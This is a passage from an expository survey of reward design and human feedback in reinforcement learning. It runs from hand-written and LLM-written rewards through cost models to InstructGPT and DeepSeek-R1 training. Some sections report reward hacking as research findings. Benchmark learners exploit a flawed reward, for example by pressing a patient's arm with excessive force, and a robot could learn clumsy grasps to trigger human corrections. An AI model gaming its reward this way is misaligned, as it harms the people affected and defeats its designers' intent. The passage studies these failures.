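The main cause was that people scored each situation by how good it seemed at that moment. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and -1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these numbers is to stand by the water and drink for ever, which earns 0.3 at nearly every step, even though the order of the scores looks sensible. Going for food risks a penalty of 1 for every step the learner is both hungry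 and thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the learner has only a 39 per cent chance of getting there without becoming thirsty.

The learner that paces by the door on the five squares has the same problem. To avoid it, the person writing the reward has to know how the learner adds up and discounts rewards, and only 30 per cent of these experts mentioned anything like this. If the learner treats feedback as a judgement of its actions, the trainer can praise a step towards the food even though that step changes neither hunger nor thirst.

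Booth and colleagues also report that 68 per cent of the people they could test (15 of 22) had fitted their reward function too closely to their own algorithm. These people had tried and discarded a function that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test was loose, because a win with any one algorithm was enough and the required margin was 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, an average of 4 steps per 200-step episode. But some gaps were much larger. One participant discarded a function that kept a standard learner fed for 138,092 steps in total and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031.

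### Rewards for driving

Professional designers make similar mistakes in harder tasks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers, nearly all from respected journals or conferences, that used reinforcement learning to drive a car. At least 13 rewarded the car for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such rewards can discourage the car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian when it should. The review examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of these discussed whether its bonuses were of a kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

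The review includes a test of reward functions that needs no training run. It compares the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check gave the crash a higher score.

A second test asks how often a car may crash before the reward function would rather leave it parked. Suppose that a successful 10-kilometre drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway costs 50. Five successful drives cancel out one crash, so the function approves of any car that drives more than 55 kilometres per crash. By this measure, none of the nine functions demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from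 a racing game, where this standard doesn't apply.)

A designer might have a good reason to be lenient. In the example, requiring 100,000 safe drives for each crash would take a crash penalty of about a million points. A learner that still drives badly would correctly learn never to move, and so would never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving gets better. The designer then needs still more knowledge of the learner to match the reward to its progress.

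### Checking a reward without training a learner

Researchers have turned the first of these tests into a score. A person ranks several runs, the reward function ranks the same runs, and the score compares the two rankings. If $P$ pairs of runs come out in the same order and $Q$ in the opposite order, with no ties, the score is

$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Suppose a person ranks four options from best to worst: a safe drive, staying parked, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and a certain crash. If the reward function puts the gamble above staying parked but otherwise agrees, five of the six pairs match and one does not, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

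Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested whether this score helps. Over several rounds, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. With only the functions to look at, they chose correctly 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than guessing. With the score, they chose correctly 93 per cent of the time and took about half as long, although the time difference wasn't statistically significant. These times don't include ranking the 12 example runs. The experiment used the task's own score to rank them, but in practice an expert would have to do it.

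Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two existing ones. In Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing simulation. They could see at once how each change affected the reward totals for a set of recorded landings, so they didn't need to train a learner between attempts. Six of them also saw the alignment score.

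| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 6 |
| Average number of weight changes | 50 | 44 |
| Learners' success at landing on the pad | 20% | 63% |

The group with the score also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The groups are tiny, and one complete success and four complete failures would give the 20 per cent. Still, people with research degrees needed dozens of changes to set eight numbers, even though someone else had already chosen the features. The score relied on one researcher's judgements of 148 pairs of landings. A program can fit the reward directly to those judgements, without manual tuning. Muslimani and colleagues later did this with a new fitting method that matched or beat the usual one on three simulated tasks.

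### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. In Eureka, a method from 2024, the model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate functions. Eureka trains a learner on each one and keeps the function whose learner performed best. The model then uses a record of how the value of each part of that function changed during training to write new versions.

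*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a benchmark published in October 2026, compares Eureka with five later methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most of the methods generated eight reward functions in each of five rounds, so one search trained 40 learners. At a million steps per learner, a search takes 40 million steps, but it takes 800 million on a group of tasks in which a robot cares for a patient. The reward functions varied widely in quality, and in one round on a button-pressing task, the best led to 89 per cent success and the worst to none.

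The methods performed similarly, and of 30 design choices tested one by one, only four clearly helped. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights on the same terms, as the human designers of the Lunar Lander reward had done. One method, CARD, trained for only about a tenth as many steps as the others. It did worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest, which means that much of the computation in a large search may add little.

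These methods remove most of the work of writing a reward function, but someone still has to define success. Most of them rank their candidates by the benchmark's own score, which people wrote. Others use a second model to judge images of the learner's behaviour. To check the results, two of the researchers rated video clips on whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On simple manipulation tasks, their completion ratings largely agreed with the benchmark's score, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on tasks with a humanoid robot.

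Some of the high scores came from behaviour that nobody would want. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Nine humanoid learners earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple movements that the researchers wrote by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking on the spot, scored about as well. The fault therefore lay in the benchmark's human-written reward, and a better search would only exploit it more thoroughly.

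People also had to correct the checking. The judging model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls its human study small, and both raters were among its authors, but any rater would count a robot that could injure a patient as a failure. With machine-written rewards, people spend less time on code and more on describing the task precisely and watching what the learner does.

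### What a judgement costs

A single judgement of behaviour is cheap. Christiano and colleagues' raters took about five seconds per judgement at the slow end of their range. At that speed a person makes 720 judgements an hour, so at $20 an hour each one costs just under three cents. Longer behaviour costs more to judge, because nobody can judge a 30-second drive in five seconds.

A trainer who gives feedback live is also paid for the time between judgements. In *Bowling*, trainers pressed a key about once a second, so they spent little time waiting. Someone watching a slow robot may have a useful judgement to make only every minute or so, in which case a label that takes five seconds to give costs a minute's wages.

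Trainers also tire, so later hours of judging may be less useful than the first. Collecting 20,000 labels at five seconds each takes almost 28 hours, which usually means several people, and they will sometimes disagree. In the robot benchmark, the correlation between the two raters was 0.83 on whether a task was complete and only 0.54 on whether the movement was natural.

Asking several raters the same question can reduce errors. If each rater is wrong one time in ten and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three raters is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, but each judgement costs three times as much. Adding raters doesn't help when they share a mistake or want different things.

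A designer also has to decide whether the system or the person starts the feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested both options in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted crates while a robot carried them, and gave the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept enough distance from others. The system asked 21 people for a rating after every third crate delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open the rating window whenever they liked.

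| | System asked | Person offered |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of ratings that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Afterwards the participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. The ratings people volunteered matched these answers much better than the ratings the system requested. The volunteered ratings also seemed slightly more sensitive to how close the robot had come to hitting the person, but that evidence is weak. People who can choose when to give a rating can react when the robot comes too close, whereas the system's request came just after a successful delivery, when there was little to complain about.

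Coroiu and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in mental workload or time per rating, and conclude that asking produces more data without more effort. But if each rating takes about as long and people give 76 per cent more of them, they spend more time on ratings overall. The study does not show whether either kind of feedback teaches better, since no robot learned from the ratings. The wording of the question may also have raised the share of positive answers, because the robot stopped automatically before any collision and so always kept a literally "sufficient" distance.

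### A formula for both routes

The cost of teaching one task is roughly

$$C = R\,(E\,w + T\,p) + \frac{L\,s}{3600}\,v$$

$R$ is the number of design rounds. In each round, an engineer works $E$ hours at an hourly wage $w$, and the learner trains for $T$ hours at a price of $p$ per hour. $L$ is the number of labels, $s$ is the number of seconds each label takes, and $v$ is the rater's hourly wage.

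The figures in the next table are invented. The first task uses a real robot that costs $50 an hour to run, and the second is a computer game with a built-in score. The engineer earns $80 an hour and the raters earn $20. Each label takes a rater five seconds.

| | Robot, written reward | Robot, feedback | Game, built-in score | Game, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design rounds | 3 | 1 | 1 | none |
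| Engineer hours per round | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| Training hours per round | 20 | 5 | 1,000 | not counted |
| Price of a training hour | $50 | $50 | $0.05 | not counted |
| Labels | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | $3,960 | $292 | $90 | $556 |

Designing the robot's reward function costs $320 in wages and $1,000 in robot time per round, or $3,960 for three rounds. With feedback, 1,500 labels take just over two hours and cost $42, and five hours of robot time cost $250. For the game, writing the reward function takes half an hour of engineering, which costs $40, and 1,000 hours of simulated play cost $50. With feedback, the labels for the game cost $556, and the total is about $606 if the learner needs the same 1,000 hours of play.

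Some of the assumptions favour feedback. A live trainer would have to watch the robot for all five hours, which would cost $100 instead of $42. A learner trained on a reward model may also need as much practice as any other. With 20 robot hours, the feedback route costs $1,042, not much less than the $1,320 for a written reward that works the first time. The formula also omits the work of building a learner that can use feedback. If that took more than about 46 engineer hours for this one robot, the written reward would be cheaper.

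### What tips the balance

A mistake in the reward costs more when trials are expensive. Robot time makes up $3,000 of the $3,960, so every design round that feedback avoids saves a lot of money. Whether a language model should write the reward also depends on the price of a trial. A search that trains 40 learners for 20 hours each would cost $40,000 on the real robot, but $40 in a simulator at five cents an hour.

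Cheap trials alone don't make the written reward cheaper than feedback. If the robot's training ran in that simulator, three design rounds would still cost $963, almost all of it wages, while feedback would cost about $42. The written reward is cheaper for the game mainly because the game's score already measures success. If an engineer had to design that score in three rounds of four hours each, the written reward would cost $1,110, and labels would be cheaper.

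Reusing the reward function can reverse this result. Once it is written, each further training run costs only $50 in computing, whereas a team that collects new labels for every run pays $606 each time. The written reward therefore becomes cheaper from the second run. The team can avoid paying for new labels each time by training a reward model on the first set and reusing it.

Designed rewards and rewards learned from feedback both need checking before they are reused in a new setting. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a designed reward is reliable only for the situations its designer had in mind, and that a learner should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. One example is the experts whose rewards worked with food and water in neighbouring corners but failed with them in opposite corners. Larian and colleagues showed that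 rewards learned from feedback in a single environment have the same weakness. A reward that has to work in many settings therefore needs new checks or labels in some of them.

The two costs grow differently as the required standard rises. Once a learner is good, small improvements can take many more comparisons, and raters may no longer be able to tell which of two expert moves is better. A built-in score works at any level of skill. With the invented prices, another 10,000 hours of simulated play cost $500, about as much as 18,000 labels. If a robot only has to do a job acceptably, a person may be able to stop giving feedback after an afternoon.

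## Combining human feedback with environment reward

A learner taught only by human feedback can't do much better than its trainer's judgement allows, and it stops improving when the trainer stops. In Tetris, TAMER learners levelled off far below the best programs that learned from the game's own score. Environment reward defines success exactly but often arrives late. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human feedback as rich but flawed and environment reward as poor but flawless. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) They looked for a way to combine the fast early learning that human feedback gives with the high final performance that environment reward gives.

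### Eight ways to join the signals

Knox and Stone took two feedback models from learners that people had already trained with TAMER, one from the best of 19 trainers and the other from a trainer near the middle of the group. Each model, $\hat H(s,a)$, predicts the trainer's approval. They gave each model to Sarsa, which then trained on Mountain Car for 500 episodes with the environment reward of -1 per step.

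| How Sarsa used the feedback model | Reward over the whole run, compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|
| Added its predictions to the environment reward, with a shrinking weight | Better |
| Treated its prediction as one more feature | Worse |
| Started the Q-values from its predictions | Not consistently better |
| Added its predictions to the Q-values at all times, with a fixed weight | Better |
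| Gained an extra action, "do what the model prefers" | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
| Added its predictions to the Q-values only when choosing an action, with a shrinking weight | Best |
| Let the model choose the action, with a shrinking probability | Second best |
| Turned its predictions into potential-based bonuses | Little difference |

The best technique, which Knox and Stone later named *action biasing*, picks the action

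$$a = \arg\max_a\big[\,Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

where the weight $\beta$ shrinks by 2 per cent after every episode. Suppose that action A is really worth 1 and action B is worth 0.8, but the trainer mistakenly preferred B, so the model predicts 1 for B and 0 for A. With a starting weight of 1, B scores 1.8 against 1 and the learner takes it. After 80 episodes the weight has fallen below 0.2 and the learner switches to A, provided it has tried A often enough to know its value. The trainer's mistake slows the learner down but doesn't set its final level.

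Adding the predicted human feedback to the environment reward is riskier than action biasing, because the Q-values then estimate a mixture of the two, and the learner can get stuck repeating a cycle of actions with high predicted feedback while the weight on the predictions is high. Action biasing leaves the Q-values as estimates of the environment reward alone. The second-best technique, *control sharing*, does too, but it switches abruptly between following the predictions and following the Q-values.

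The starting Q-values also mattered. Sarsa alone did best when they started at 0, which favours untried actions. With a feedback model, this worked against the trainer, because the learner took the recommended actions first, their values fell, and the actions the trainer disliked began to look better. Almost every technique did better when the values started at about -120, roughly the total reward for reaching the flag from a bad position with a good policy.

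These results are somewhat biased in the techniques' favour, because Knox and Stone tried four to six weights for each and reported the best. Even so, most of the techniques that beat Sarsa after 500 episodes had a better final score than Sarsa did after 1,000.

### A second task, and a trainer who can step in

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful techniques on Mountain Car and on cart pole, a task in which the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compared each technique with Sarsa alone and with the feedback model alone, both over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing beat both baselines on both measures in both tasks. Adding the feedback model's predictions to the Q-values at all times did so only on cart pole, where adding them to the reward made no significant difference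 even at the best weight.

Knox and Stone also varied the weight by several powers of ten, since a designer with a new task won't know the right one. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, judged by how badly they did at the worst weight, how wide the range of helpful weights was, and whether one weight worked for both tasks. Adding feedback to the reward, the method researchers most often suggested at the time, did worst. They concluded that feedback helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly and changes the Q-value updates less.

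In these tests the trainer had finished before Sarsa began. Knox and Stone also built a version in which the trainer can step in at any time, so the weight has to be high where the trainer has recently taught and low elsewhere. They set it by

$$\beta = c\,\frac{e \cdot f}{\lVert f \rVert_1}$$

Here $f$ lists how strongly the current situation activates each feature, $e$ records on a scale from 0 to 1 how recently the learner was trained while that feature was active, and $c$ is the maximum weight. If a situation activates a recently trained feature at 0.8 and an untrained one at 0.2, the weight is 0.8 of the maximum. After the trainer leaves, every entry in $e$ shrinks and the environment reward comes to determine what the learner does.

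One of the two researchers acted as the trainer, in sessions of about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for cart pole. Both techniques beat Sarsa on both tasks, and even in the weakest case they earned almost twice Sarsa's reward. Training from the first episode helped more than training that began 20 or 25 episodes later. In three of four comparisons, though, learners that had practised alone gained more from the trainer than new learners did, and in the fourth they gained about the same. With three runs per condition, none of these differences is statistically reliable.

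### Labels as noisy evidence

Action biasing still turns "good" into a number that someone has to weigh against the Q-values. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid this by treating each "good" or "bad" as evidence about whether the action was right, much as the action-signalling learners do. Their program, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more positive than negative labels, the probability that it is right is

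$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. A surplus of one "good" label gives 0.8, and a surplus of three gives 0.98. If $C$ is 0.5, the labels are random and the result is 0.5 however many there are. If $C$ is 0.55, the learner needs a surplus of 14 labels to be as confident as it is with a surplus of two when $C$ is 0.8.

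Advise also assumes that each state has only one right action, so a label on one action is evidence about the others. On the five squares, a "bad" for going left supports going right as much as a "good" for going right does.

The learner uses a version of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each Q-value is, so it can estimate from its own experience the probability that each action is best. For each action, Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the trainer's labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the labels give the action "right" a probability of 0.94 and the learner's experience gives it 0.3. The combined probability is 0.87, so the learner mostly follows the trainer. If the learner's own estimate later falls to 0.01, the combined probability drops to 0.14. The trainer's influence fades as the learner becomes more certain, so nobody has to set a schedule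 for it.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on tiny versions of the games *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, using a program as the trainer so they could control how often it gave labels and how often the labels were wrong. The table gives the gain in reward over 300 episodes of *Pac-Man*, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. A value of 0 means the trainer made no difference.

| Labels | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added to reward |
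|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| On one action in ten, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| On every action, 55 per cent right | -0.01 | -0.33 | -2.87 | -0.47 |
| On half the actions, 80 per cent right | 0.13 | 0.25 | -0.18 | 0.17 |

(The headings and the numerical settings in the published results conflict over which of the two middle rows is which. The order here follows the headings, which fit the discussion of the results and a follow-up test.)

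When the labels were nearly useless, Advise lost almost nothing, while the other methods did worse than a learner with no trainer. With moderately good labels, action biasing did better than Advise in *Pac-Man* but worse in *Frogger*. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods' three settings for perfect labels and did not retune them. With those settings, the other methods gained almost nothing from feedback in a larger *Frogger* with 33,360 states, while Advise still helped.

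Advise needs an estimate of $C$. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the learner nearly ignore the trainer. An estimate of 1 sped up learning in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a poor policy when labels are rare.

The formula also assumes that the trainer's mistakes are independent, but a person's mistakes often aren't. A trainer who wrongly believes that left is correct may praise it ten times, and with $C$ at 0.8 the learner becomes 99.9999 per cent sure of the wrong action. Only very strong evidence from the environment could outweigh that. The simulated trainer made random errors, so the tests don't cover this case or the problem of working out which action a late key press refers to. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extended the method to larger tasks with a neural network that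 also estimates whether each label was right, but they too tested it only in simulation.

### More to the left

A trainer can also give a direction of improvement, such as "more to the left". This *relative feedback* contains more information than "bad", and the trainer doesn't need to know the exact right action. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) fits a model to such labels and uses it to improve the learner's choices during reinforcement learning. If the learner proposes a heading 60 degrees too far to the right, the model might turn it 20 degrees to the left, then take the new heading as input and turn it again, until it predicts that no further change is needed. The learner uses this guidance in every second episode and explores by itself in the others. After a set number of episodes, the guidance stops.

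The researchers tested the method on a simulated billiards game and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. Both tasks gave sparse rewards. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut the number of training steps by about a third, and it took five times as many "good" or "bad" labels to do the same. The robot learned almost nothing without guidance, but it learned to reach the goal with 350 to 500 relative labels or almost ten times as many "good" or "bad" labels. One reason for the difference is that only about one random heading in nine lies within 20 degrees of the right one, so most "good" or "bad" labels are "bad" and leave the learner with many other headings to choose from.

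On the walking task, demonstrations did better still with 50 to 100 labels, probably because heading straight for the goal was nearly good enough. The trainer in all of these comparisons was a program. In a separate test, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes. The robot learned in simulation from these labels and the reward, then walked through real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

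### Taking the controls of a real robot

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches a robot arm practise and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is about to fail. These corrections show the robot what to do instead, but the operator has to be able to do the task with the robot.

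The environment reward comes from a program that scores camera images 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The researchers train it on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect. They then record 20 to 30 demonstrations and let the robot practise. An operator steps in to correct it, often at first and less as it improves. The learner draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and corrections and half from all of its recent practice.

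| Task | Hours of training | Success by imitation alone | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, imitation learning from the same amount of human data averaged 49.7 per cent success, while HIL-SERL reached 100 per cent on every task and worked 1.8 times as fast as imitation learning. The reward accounts for this improvement, because a learner that only copies its operator is not trained to become quicker or more reliable than the operator. Unlike the other tasks, the Jenga task used no human corrections, because nobody can correct a whip in flight. The robot learned it from 30 demonstrations and the reward.

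Other researchers have had less success with HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports a rerun on five real tasks in which it averaged 58 per cent success after 81 minutes, and only 10 per cent on an assembly task. The paper's own method averaged 82.5 per cent after 63 minutes and reduced the rate of human intervention from 47 to 32 per cent. The rerun suggests that the original figures depend on the set-up and perhaps on the operator's skill, but it doesn't refute them, because it used different tasks and served as the baseline for a rival method.

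Corrections are also less reliable than they look. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks. The supervisors stepped in when progress had stalled for a while, rather than at a single bad move. Their corrections were worse than their own demonstrations and often followed a different plan from the one the robot ended up with, such as gripping an object from the other side. A robot that faithfully copies such corrections learns a mixture of plans. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, also assumes corrections vary in quality.

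Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus to every move a person makes during a correction, but estimates future reward from a second set of Q-values, learned from the environment reward alone. Suppose a clumsy grasp makes the person take over, and the correction earns a bonus of 0.5. With a single set of Q-values and a discount rate of 0.9, the clumsy grasp would gain 0.45 for leading to the correction, and the robot would learn to grasp clumsily so that the person takes over. With separate sets, the bonus raises the value of the correction but not of the grasp that led to it. As the person steps in less often, the bonuses become a smaller share of the data and their effect fades.

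In tests on a real robot arm with one operator, Teegavarapu and colleagues found success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of rival methods, with almost 30 per cent less human effort. They also tested two harder tasks on two-armed robots that started with a policy pretrained on other data. The robots put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts, against none for the best rival method. They poured coffee beans from a test tube in 7 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the best rival.

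The main burden is still on the operator, who has to watch throughout training, which takes an hour or more. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with slightly higher success. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe fatigue, slow reactions and expense as a "human bottleneck" and try to get the benefit of corrections with no person present during training.

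### When the reward should not come last

Most of these methods let the trainer influence the learner early and the environment reward determine its final behaviour. This fails if there is no usable reward. Suppose the door on the five squares gives no reward and the learner uses control sharing. The feedback model chooses each move with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 per cent per episode, so after 100 episodes it chooses only 13 per cent of the moves. The rest come from Q-values that are all 0, and the learner is back to wandering. A learner with only feedback, like the simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues taught to do backflips, has to keep its model of the trainer's judgement permanently.

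A very rare reward causes a similar failure if the trainer's influence fades before the learner finds it. HIL-SERL avoids this because its demonstrations and corrections reach success from the start, and because a camera can recognise a finished assembly. Tasks whose success is harder to see, such as natural movement, have no such reward.

The order also fails when the reward contradicts a trainer who is right. In the example of actions A and B, the learner gave up the trainer's choice after 80 episodes because the reward favoured A. That is the intended result if the trainer was mistaken. But if the reward was badly written, like the driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked, the learner unlearns good behaviour in the same way. Giving the reward the final say makes sense only if the designer trusts it more than the trainer.

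To teach a preference, feedback can instead come after reward training. Schiavi and colleagues took a walking robot that had already learned from reward and passed obstacles on the left as often as on the right. After about 500 labels, again from a program, it passed on the preferred side 96 per cent of the time and still reached its goal as often as before. The correction is a separate layer on top of the old policy, so no later reward training weakens it. The method works only for small adjustments. When they moved the robot to a very different building, the same number of labels did not raise its success rate of 68 per cent, and when the corrections could turn it in any direction, its collisions rose from 4 to 21 per cent.

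## Human judgement and checkable rewards in language model training

Developers of language models use both human feedback and environment reward, often on the same model. The learner's state is the prompt plus the text it has written so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The model has already learned to predict text from the internet, so it doesn't start with random moves like the learner on the five squares. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely. The reward comes either from people's preferences or from a program that checks the result.

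### Forty labellers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model meant to do what its users ask. They hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry formula.

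Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the comparisons within a ranking overlap. There are only 24 ways to order four answers, so a ranking of four gives at most 4.6 bits of information, not the six bits that six independent comparisons could give. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It did much better when they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

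The last stage needed no new labels. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. To limit over-optimisation, the researchers subtracted a penalty when the model drifted from its starting point.

The contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time over GPT-3, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Contractors who took no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The two training stages for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

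These results came from noisy labels. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison. If all contractors made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and each comparison would have given about a third of a bit of information. The reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from 72 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 70 per cent.

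### Answers that a program can check

If a question has a known answer, a program can replace the labeller. *ReSyn* (2026) describes this method, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each question comes with a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely.

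The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's first model, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. A program compared its final answers to mathematics problems with reference answers and ran its code for programming problems on test cases. Answers that kept the reasoning in a marked section earned a second reward of equal weight. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

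At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek puts the cost of this training at $202,000, excluding the original model, so each answer cost just under four cents. People taking two minutes to judge each answer would have needed about 177,000 hours, which would cost $3.5 million at $20 an hour.

People still did much of the work behind the reward signal, but before training. DeepSeek's reasoning data contained about 88,000 problems, many of them from exams, programming contests and bug reports, and people had to write the problems and determine the answers.

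| | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | About 40 contractors, through a reward model | Reference answers and test cases |
| What one result shows | Which of two answers one person prefers | Whether the final answer is correct |
| Information in one result | About a third of a bit | At most one bit |
| Human work for each new answer | None, once the reward model exists | None, once the problem exists |

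### One bit for a long answer

A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information on average, and only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10 per cent it gives 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent it gives 0.08. R1-Zero's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later twice that, so the learner could get at most one bit on average for thousands of token choices.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

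$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct. Leaving aside the reward for format, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct answer gets 1.73 and a wrong one gets -0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets 3.87. A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one, much as people praised the virtual dog's detour when it was an improvement. Here, though, the program works out the learner's usual standard from its own answers, so no person has to judge that standard.

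The advantage applies to the answer as a whole. If a correct answer contains useless steps, training makes those steps more likely too, as in the algorithms that credit every move on the route to the door. The learner can separate the useful steps from the useless ones only by averaging over many answers.

### One problem and two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model on a single problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0 to 74.0 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent after training on 1,209 problems. The 74.0 and 75.2 per cent scores are the best each run reached on the test itself, so they slightly overstate accuracy.

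Training on the sail problem alone reduces the number of problems needed, but not the number of attempts. The model wrote 1,024 answers at every training step and reached its best score after about 1.9 million answers, while the run with 1,209 problems peaked after about 1.2 million.

The reward also accounts for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues removed it but kept the rest of the training procedure, including a term that encourages varied answers, accuracy still rose to 65.4 per cent, about three-quarters of the improvement seen with the reward. The untrained model often failed to give a final answer in the required form, and Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to correcting this, whether training used one problem or many. The sail problem added a clear improvement beyond the correction of format.

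Before any training with rewards, the model gave an answer the checker accepted in 6 per cent of attempts, or about one in 16, compared with one in 1,024 for a learner guessing at the ten-choice lock. Training on internet text had already taught the model most of the mathematics and left it little to search for, so a one-bit reward was enough to bring out what it could do.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one, and training on a single problem worked better than training on larger sets. Here too, "one sample" means one problem rather than one attempt, so the result shows that the learner needs little material, but not that it needs little practice.

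### Scoring the steps

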